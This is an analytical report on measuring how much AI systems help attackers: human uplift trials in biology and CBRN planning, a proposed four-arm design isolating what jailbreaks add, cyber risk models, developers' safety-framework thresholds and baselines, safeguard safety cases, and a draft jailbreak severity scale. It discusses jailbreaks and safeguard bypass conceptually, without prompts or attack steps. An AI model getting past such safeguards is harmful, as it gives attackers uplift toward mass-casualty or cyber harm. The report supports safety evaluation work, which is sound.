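A correct answer helps only someone who can use it and couldn't easily have found it elsewhere. To test this directly, researchers run human uplift trials, in which they randomly assign people to work with an AI system and the internet or with the internet alone, give both groups the same tasks, and compare their results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is probably due to the AI. The internet-only group is the baseline because most attackers already have a search engine.

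Two studies published in February 2026 reached very different results.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Hands-on tasks over eight weeks | Questions and coding tasks, up to 13 hours each |
| Success with internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with AI as well | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Effect (95% interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

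*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which ran between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that model steps in producing a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

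The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. This one-person difference gives a risk ratio of 0.79, meaning that people with AI were about a fifth less likely to succeed. The interval around that ratio is wide enough that AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI, or more than doubled it.

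Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the data, they therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. With it, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical similar task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

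Other results suggest a modest benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial is reasonable evidence that these models didn't transform what novices could do in a laboratory in eight weeks, but it can't rule out that they helped.

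*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly received one longer task each, with or without AI. The programmers were randomly assigned to have AI or not, but the first group alternated in a fixed order. Everyone knew whether they had AI.

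Zhang and colleagues say novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, but this figure seems to be an odds ratio, like the interval they give. If so, an accuracy of 5% would rise to 18%, or 3.6 times the original, which is still a large effect. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, so the AI may have had less to add.

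### Why the results differ

Both studies used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models can't explain much of the gap. The tasks differed far more. Participants answer on-screen questions with text, which a language model can write for them, and they can copy a good answer without understanding it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI group's answers were longer and had more step-by-step lists, which suggests that some of the text came directly from the models.

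In a laboratory, someone has to turn a model's text into physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes "knowledge-based uplift" from real uplift in carrying out a task. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. The models also often gave wrong details on the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

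Many participants also didn't use the models as effectively as they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. In the computer-based study, the models alone often beat the novices who used them. On one set of questions, the models alone scored 0.492 and the novices with AI scored 0.253. People may get better at using AI, so neither study gives an upper limit on what novices could achieve with these models, let alone with newer ones.

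A later, larger trial shows how much the quality of a model's answers can differ from the uplift it gives people. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 novices write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which nobody carried out. One group used an unreleased Amazon model and another used only the internet. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

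| Area | Expert-level instruction from the model | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. The model gave expert-level instruction about equally often in the chemical and radiological areas, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Grading only the model's answers would probably not have revealed this difference.

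### What a jailbreak adds

Neither of the February studies shows what a jailbreak contributes. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off, so their trial compares a less protected system with no AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, everyone in the AI group faced whatever safeguards the models had. In what they wrote, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty obtaining sensitive information, which the paper's summary describes as reporting little difficulty despite the safeguards. Some of them may have got past a safeguard easily, and others may never have met one. Without a group that used the same models with the safeguards removed, the study can't show how much the safeguards hindered people.

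Separating these effects requires four groups, or arms, with random assignment to each. The success rates below are imaginary.

| Arm | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|
| No AI (internet only) | 5% |
| Safeguarded AI, no jailbreaks | 8% |
| Safeguarded AI, jailbreaks permitted | 17% |
| AI without safeguards | 20% |

Each pair of arms answers a different question.

| Comparison | Effect measured | Example |
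|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI minus no AI | Help available to someone who asks normally | 3 points |
| Jailbreaks permitted minus no jailbreaks | The jailbreaks' contribution | 9 points |
| No safeguards minus jailbreaks permitted | Protection that remains against people who try jailbreaks | 3 points |
| Jailbreaks permitted minus no AI | Marginal risk from people willing to jailbreak | 12 points |
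| No safeguards minus no jailbreaks | Protection against people who ask normally | 12 points |
| No safeguards minus no AI | Help the model could give with nothing in the way | 15 points |

The 9-point difference is the human counterpart of jailbreak uplift over direct requests. Both would shrink if the system gave more help to people who ask normally, but that would not make the system safer.

The third arm needs the most care. People who manage to jailbreak a system are probably more skilled than those who fail, so comparing only the successful ones with the other arms would exaggerate the effect. A fair comparison includes everyone who had permission to jailbreak, whether or not they succeeded or even tried. Time spent on jailbreaking should count toward the time allowed for the task, since a real attacker would have to spend it too. The researchers also have to decide whether participants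 must find their own jailbreaks, which measures the risk from novices working alone, or receive one that works, which measures the risk after somebody has published a jailbreak.

The tasks must also be ones the safeguards would block, or the last three arms would be nearly identical. Such tasks tend to be dangerous, which creates an ethical problem. One solution would be to make a model refuse a harmless subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did. Participants could then learn to jailbreak it without learning anything harmful, though refusals added for an experiment might be easier to get around than a developer's real safeguards.

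Sample size is another obstacle. With the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, detecting the rise from 8% to 17% takes about 210 people per arm, or 840 in all. Detecting the rise from 17% to 20% takes about 2,600 per arm. The laboratory trial took eight weeks even with fewer than 80 people per arm.

Existing trials contain parts of this design. According to Gupta and colleagues, a three-arm trial by Anthropic in 2024 gave 30 expert participants versions of Claude 3 with and without its usual safety training and found no significant uplift. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes another Anthropic trial, with 8 to 10 people per group and up to two days for planning. That trial compared the internet alone with the internet plus a version of Claude without safeguards, which is only the last comparison in the table.

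*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends also testing the AI alone. That would show whether participants improve on the model's answers, pass them on unchanged, or make them worse, as often happened in the computer-based study. Tests without people are cheaper, and *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses them to compare a biology assistant under different safeguards. It calls the resulting changes in benchmark scores "uplift" but states that these changes don't measure human capability.

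### Modelling attacks nobody can stage

Researchers can't run a trial in which people attack real companies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the effect of AI on nine kinds of cyberattack instead. Their models combine the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. "Efficacy uplift" concerns only the probability:

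efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI/probability of success without AI

An attack usually has several steps, and in the model it succeeds only if every step does. Its probability of success is therefore the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. An attack with three steps that have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50% succeeds 10% of the time. If AI raises each of the first two probabilities to 60%, the attack succeeds 18% of the time, an efficacy uplift of 1.8.

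The probabilities without AI come mainly from past attacks and published reports, most of them from before criminals widely used AI. For the probabilities with AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated how likely a step would be to succeed if the attacker had an AI able to solve a particular benchmark problem. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. After a group discussion, they estimated again.

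A computer simulation then combines the experts' answers. It repeatedly picks an expert, draws a value for each step from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The result is a range of possible success rates that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

For the other eight kinds of attack, a language model stood in for the experts. On the ransomware attacks, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Efficacy uplift uses only probabilities, so it should be less affected by this than the estimates of total harm. Small errors can still compound over many steps. If the experts overestimate each of ten steps by 5%, the efficacy uplift will be 63% too high.

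With the best AI of late 2025, efficacy uplift was above 1 for seven of the nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A ratio based on expert opinion is much weaker evidence than a trial, though critics can see which estimate to challenge.

These models don't isolate jailbreaks either, because they assume that attackers already have full use of the AI's capabilities, whether by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a model they have downloaded. Efficacy uplift therefore corresponds to AI without safeguards compared with no AI. One could add the safeguards with a simple formula. If j is the chance that an attacker gets past them, and an attacker who fails does as well as one without AI, then:

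probability of success = j × probability with AI + (1 − j) × probability without AI

In the three-step example, a j of 25% gives a success rate of 12%, and the efficacy uplift falls from 1.8 to 1.2. A jailbreak tax would reduce the uplift further by lowering the probability with AI. Using the ASR for a single attempt as j would be a mistake, because attackers can keep trying. With 60 independent attempts at a 5% chance each, j would be 95% and the efficacy uplift would return to almost 1.8.

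## Differential measures in safety frameworks and severity scales

A developer that has measured how much its AI system helps attackers must still decide how much help is too much. Leading developers set their limits in safety frameworks, which are public policies that describe which dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Some of their limits are differences, such as the help a novice gets beyond what other tools offer, while others are absolute, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. A limit on a difference needs a baseline, and a policy can stay in force for years while the tools in that baseline improve.

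### Capability thresholds and safeguard tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the usual procedure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer tests whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, beyond which it could enable severe harm without extra safeguards. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

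In the hypothetical four-group trial, the capability threshold corresponds to the 15-point difference between people using AI without safeguards and people with no AI. The release decision corresponds to the 12-point difference that remained when people could try jailbreaks. Jailbreak uplift is evidence only for the release decision. A jailbreak that always works adds no weapons risk if the model contains no useful information about weapons, but an ASR of 1% may be too high if the model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

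The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that developers often test a model's hacking ability before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. The drop between the first two tests shows the safeguards' effect only on the kind of request the testers made. If they made plain requests both times, the drop doesn't measure how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks.

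In August 2026, OpenAI made a decision about capability alone, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A developer that uses this rule has to show that a model is below the threshold, rather than wait for proof that it is above. A noninferiority test assigns the burden of proof in the same way.

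### Increase for whom, and over what

The thresholds differ in who receives the help and what the developer compares that help with. The table uses the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from 8 July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in January 2026.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with |
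|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated in the threshold |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
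| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Anyone | Nothing: the model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws |
| Google DeepMind: cyber uplift, level 1 | Not stated | Not stated, but the uplift must be enough for additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so OpenAI's baseline for biology contains almost no useful chatbots, while Anthropic's example includes early versions of today's systems. The same new model could therefore show a larger increase under OpenAI's definition than under Anthropic's.

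A past baseline is also hard to measure. The control groups in human trials use today's internet, which includes AI-generated search answers and pages written by chatbots. To recreate a 2021 baseline in 2026, researchers would have to block newer tools or estimate how much they help, and neither method is exact. If newer tools make the control group more successful, the trial will understate the increase since 2021.

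A tester can check OpenAI's cyber threshold by seeing whether a model completes an attack, without estimating what anyone could have done without the model. Meta also used absolute outcomes in January 2026, such as the automated takeover of a company network with up-to-date defences. Amazon and Microsoft instead used increases in an attacker's ability. Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools for a moderately skilled attacker, and Microsoft's High level requires "meaningful uplift" for someone with low to medium skill.

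Absolute thresholds still need a definition of the target, and the Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement on what counts as the best security practice. The standard can also change without being reworded, since a network that was well defended in 2023 may be poorly defended now.

Words such as "material" and "significant" leave more room for judgement. The Forum acknowledges that developers have to decide for themselves how much uplift is significant, and that this makes companies hard to compare. The two human trials published in February had very different results, so they could support opposite decisions under the same word. In their trial of an Amazon model, Gupta and colleagues made "material" measurable by setting a minimum gain. Other developers could choose a different minimum, but they would have to defend it.

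The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises the frameworks of five companies, including these three, for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, does have a number, and it measures a difference in the speed of progress. One way to cross it is for progress to reach twice the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions. If capabilities normally grew as though a developer had increased its effective computing power ninefold in a year, twice that rate would mean 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

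A threshold for one person can also miss an increase spread over many people. Suppose AI raises the chance that a novice carries out a serious attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, and 1,000 novices try. The expected number of successful attacks rises by one. If AI raises the chance for an expert team from 20% to 50%, the expected number rises by only 0.3, although the expert attack might do far more damage. The Forum lists whether to count cumulative uplift or uplift to one actor as an open question.

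### What the laws count

California and the European Union now legally require parts of these frameworks. Both let developers set many of their own thresholds, but they treat the baseline differently.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk partly by an absolute amount of harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The definition also involves a comparison with existing sources, because it excludes risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

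Because of that condition, a developer can cite a textbook or a website under this exception, but not a competitor's chatbot. The rule keeps the simplest argument for a comparison, that repeating information from a library book adds little danger, while preventing two AI companies from citing each other's models to justify their own. It covers only information, so it gives less guidance about a model that carries out an attack itself.

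Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, agree to define risk tiers by model capability and to decide which risks are acceptable. The Code's description of chemical and biological attack risk includes a significant lowering of the barriers attackers face, which is a change relative to some baseline. A METR (2025) compliance template makes the comparison more explicit. Certain protections against theft apply only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, because there would be little point in protecting a weaker model when thieves could download a better one.

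OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published framework under both the California law and the EU Code, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. A single model may therefore be subject to a threshold with a 2021 baseline, a law that excludes other AI models from the comparison, and a code under which some duties depend on what others have already released.

### Marginal risk and open models

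The comparison with existing tools became prominent in the debate over open-weight models in 2024. Critics of open release pointed to harmful things people could do with a downloaded model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the relevant quantity was marginal risk, the risk beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing technology already made possible. They found that research at the time was insufficient to establish how large this risk was for open models.

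Their framework starts with a specific threat. An analyst identifies the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and considers how easily the defences could adapt. To assess AI-written phishing emails, for example, the analyst would need to know how many phishing emails criminals already send, how many the spam filters stop, and whether better writing gets more of them through, because an open model's ability to write a phishing email doesn't show that it increases the threat.

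Marginal risk is a strong argument against counting every harmful answer as new danger. HarmBench showed that some of these answers can be found with a quick search, and blocking them burdens honest users for little benefit. Marginal risk also focuses attention on the models that would change what attackers can do.

OpenAI used comparisons of this kind before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, because an attacker who downloads a model can do the same. The retrained version performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High capability threshold for biology. That comparison supports the absolute claim that the open model was also below the threshold. The researchers also compared it with other open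 models, which helps show what its release would add. Later findings can't easily change the release decision, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

### The moving baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline rises as developers release stronger models. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing some attack with the tools of 2023, and a developer may release a model only if it adds no more than 3 percentage points to the novice's chance with existing tools. If five successive models each add 2 points, all five meet the limit, but the novice's chance rises to 15%.

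| Release | Chance of success | Increase over the previous release | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

All five models pass if each developer compares its model with the best one already available, even though the chance of success has tripled by the end. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep". With the 2023 baseline, the second model would have failed.

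A related problem arises even when nothing improves. Suppose two companies each offer a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 15%. Each company can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, because if it withdrew its model, attackers would use the other. But withdrawing both models would lower the chance of success by 10 percentage points. A regulator who examined one company at a time would miss this joint effect.

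A fixed baseline avoids both problems, but the Forum warns that it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones continue, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If anyone can already download a model that gives a 15% chance of success, blocking an equally capable model does little to protect the public. Blocking it may still help if the downloadable model needs expensive hardware or specialist knowledge, because the two models are then not equally useful to the attackers who concern the regulator.

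In mid-2025, the Forum's members combined the approaches in different ways. Microsoft compared a model with other tools, including open-weight models, and Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that were not possible with existing tools, including other leading models. Google allowed itself to lower security if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had not demonstrably caused severe harm. The condition about demonstrated harm is weaker than it looks, because investigators may take a long time to connect an attack to a particular model.

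OpenAI could relax its safeguard requirements if a competitor had verifiably released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than that competitor. Two companies that both followed the last condition couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if a third company had weaker safeguards, both could still lower theirs to just above its level.

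Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

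The argument is based on a real problem, since an attacker who can't use one company's model may use another's. But by the same argument, every company has a reason to wait. Anthropic has responded with commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse changes it made in version 3.0.

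After the change, Anthropic still uses 2023 as the example baseline in its threshold for novel weapons. Its description of the threat therefore has a fixed date, while the industry-wide part of its response depends on what competitors do. Some of its plans for safeguards use the company's own past performance as the baseline. It intends to keep filters at least as robust as its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons. That standard prevents the filters from getting weaker, but matching the old ones may not be enough for a more capable model.

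The Frontier Model Forum describes the baseline question as unresolved and suggests that developers could promise safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to check. Developers could also publish both the increase over a fixed past baseline and the increase over today's tools, for the same reason that a jailbreak report should give both harm rates. In the five-model example, they would report an increase of 2 points over existing models and 10 points over the 2023 baseline. Readers might still disagree about whether to allow the release, but developers could not present the 2-point increase as the whole change.

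### From jailbreaking effort to remaining risk

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer needs to estimate how much of the danger the safeguards remove. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then enters that measurement into a mathematical model of how many attackers would give up and how much harm the rest would cause.

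Suppose 100 people a year attempt a particular attack. Without AI, 5 succeed, and with unrestricted use of a new model, 15 would. The next table shows invented figures for how many attackers would get past safeguards that take different amounts of work to bypass. It assumes that attackers who don't get past the safeguards succeed at the same rate as people without AI.

| Work needed to get past the safeguards | Attackers who manage it | Additional successful attacks per year |
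|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 |
| 10 hours | 40% | 4 |
| 100 hours | 5% | 0.5 |

If the developer accepts at most one additional attack a year, safeguards that take 100 hours to defeat are strong enough, but those that take 10 hours are not. An attack success rate (ASR) alone couldn't support this conclusion, because testers with unlimited time may defeat both sets of safeguards.

The estimate can change after release. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, the effort falls to almost nothing and the rate of additional attacks returns to 10 a year. A developer that fixes the problem in two weeks adds about 0.4 attacks, for a yearly total of 0.9, which is still within the limit. One that takes two months adds about 1.6, for a total of 2.1. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues therefore have the developer update the estimate throughout deployment, so that it serves as a warning as well as a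 condition for release.

The weakest part of such a calculation is the share of attackers who persist. If 10% rather than 5% would spend 100 hours, the expected number of additional attacks doubles to one a year, which is the limit. Researchers can't easily survey would-be terrorists about what they are willing to do. Testers may also be more skilled than most attackers, in which case the safeguards would be stronger than the testers' hours suggest. Or testers may miss a method that a large online community would find. The costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* could replace hours as the measure of effort, but someone would still have to estimate how many attackers would pay.

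The method doesn't remove the baseline problem either. If an open model already raised the number of successes from 5 to 15, the new model would add no attacks in any row of the table, however weak its safeguards were. A developer preparing a safety case has to decide whether to include that open model in the baseline, and the decision could determine whether the new model is released.

### Claude Fable 5 and the argument from other models

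Anthropic had to publicly defend a comparison with other models after export controls led it to briefly suspend Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the announcement of the model's return to 30 June and says the episode set off wider debates about open models and about countries' control over the AI they depend on. The model was available worldwide again by 3 July, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

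Once Fable 5 was back in service, Anthropic published a detailed account of what its cybersecurity filters should block. The filters are meant to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic assigns a lower-risk category to flaws that other models or tools can already find. It argues that attackers gain little from one more model with the same ability, while defenders can use it to find and repair the flaws. It also notes that the US government has long considered responsible disclosure of newly found flaws to be in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

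This is a marginal-risk argument about individual answers, and it is reasonable if the other models are equivalent, but that is hard to check. A weaker model that finds a flaw once in 1,000 attempts doesn't help attackers as much as one that finds it every time. A tester who already knows where the flaw is may also unintentionally give the weaker model a hint, for instance by showing it only the relevant file. A fair test would give both models the same code, instructions and number of attempts, and would include code with no known flaw to measure how often each model raises a false alarm.

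A government has reasons to want more than evidence of equivalence. It is responsible for the combined effect of all the models, so the same weakness in several of them may be a reason to act against several rather than none. It may also worry about flaws that nobody has tested for yet, because if a jailbreak removes a safeguard in general, the reported examples show only some of what it makes possible. But suspending a model immediately takes it away from defenders, while attackers who can use a similar model lose little.

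Anthropic responded with stricter filtering as well as argument. For Fable 5, it widened what it calls the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the filters block to catch more dangerous ones. It expects to block a large fraction of the lower-risk security requests, including some it would prefer to allow. The wider margin should reduce the harm rate under attack but increase wrongful refusals.

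The company also opened a programme for security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave criticises how developers had handled such reports. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several of these companies before release. According to Gleave, developers listen but dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act. Without an agreed measure of severity, outside researchers have little basis for challenging developers.

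### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published with its account of the filters, is an attempt to provide that measure. Anthropic wants companies and governments to be able to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. According to Resilient Cyber, the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws.

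An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

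The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may not lower the result but may raise it, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon or if one output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself.

A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad, easy and well known it is. If risk is roughly the product of several factors, such as the help per attack and the number of attacks, then the logarithm of the risk is the sum of their logarithms. Adding scores therefore approximates multiplying the factors, provided each step on the scale is several times as serious as the last. But if any factor is zero, the product is zero, and ordinary addition can't reproduce this, so the scale needs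 a separate rule for jailbreaks that add no capability.

The rule also makes the boundary between a capability gain of 0 and 1 unusually important, because the other three scores are ignored at 0 but all count at 1. A small change in one judgement could therefore move a jailbreak that is broad, easy to use and already public up by more than one level. Developers have an interest in a low rating, so they will probably argue most about that judgement.

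A technique's CJS level can differ sharply from its jailbreak uplift. A technique that raises the harm rate from 1% to 95% would be CJS-0 if free tools gave attackers the same results. One that rarely works could be rated Critical if it once revealed an unknown flaw in software that millions of organisations use, because the assessor may raise the level for a single output. The capability gain is also lower if a jailbreak produces many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, a loss that the jailbreak tax partly measures.

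On the severity scale, the highest score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Most safety frameworks focus on novices. The Frontier Model Forum observed that company thresholds for cyberattacks generally don't address what highly skilled, well-funded groups could do with AI, although these groups may be able to cause the most harm. The scale partly fills that gap, but a jailbreak that helps thousands of novices with simple attacks could get a low score for capability gain, and the other axes would have to compensate.

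Anthropic's example shows how the same model behavior can receive different severity ratings when the baseline, meaning the attacker's alternatives, changes. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and rates the jailbreak's severity above zero. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

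For Log4Shell, the lower rating is clearly right. Defenders have had years to repair the flaw, and the scanners that reduce the attacker's gain also help defenders find it. The reasoning is weaker when the alternative is another company's AI model. The draft counts comparable publicly deployed resources among the attacker's existing tools, so if several chatbots had the same weakness, an assessor could rate each new jailbreak as adding nothing. California's rule about publicly available information would not allow that comparison. A severity scale could adapt that rule by scoring the capability gain twice, once with other AI models among the attacker's existing tools and once without them.

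Each score also needs a date and a list of the tools in the comparison. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a score fell from High to None because the developer fixed the jailbreak or because attackers no longer need it.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The reported criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. Capability gain is still a difference, so two companies will rate the same jailbreak alike only if they agree on what the attacker could have done without it.
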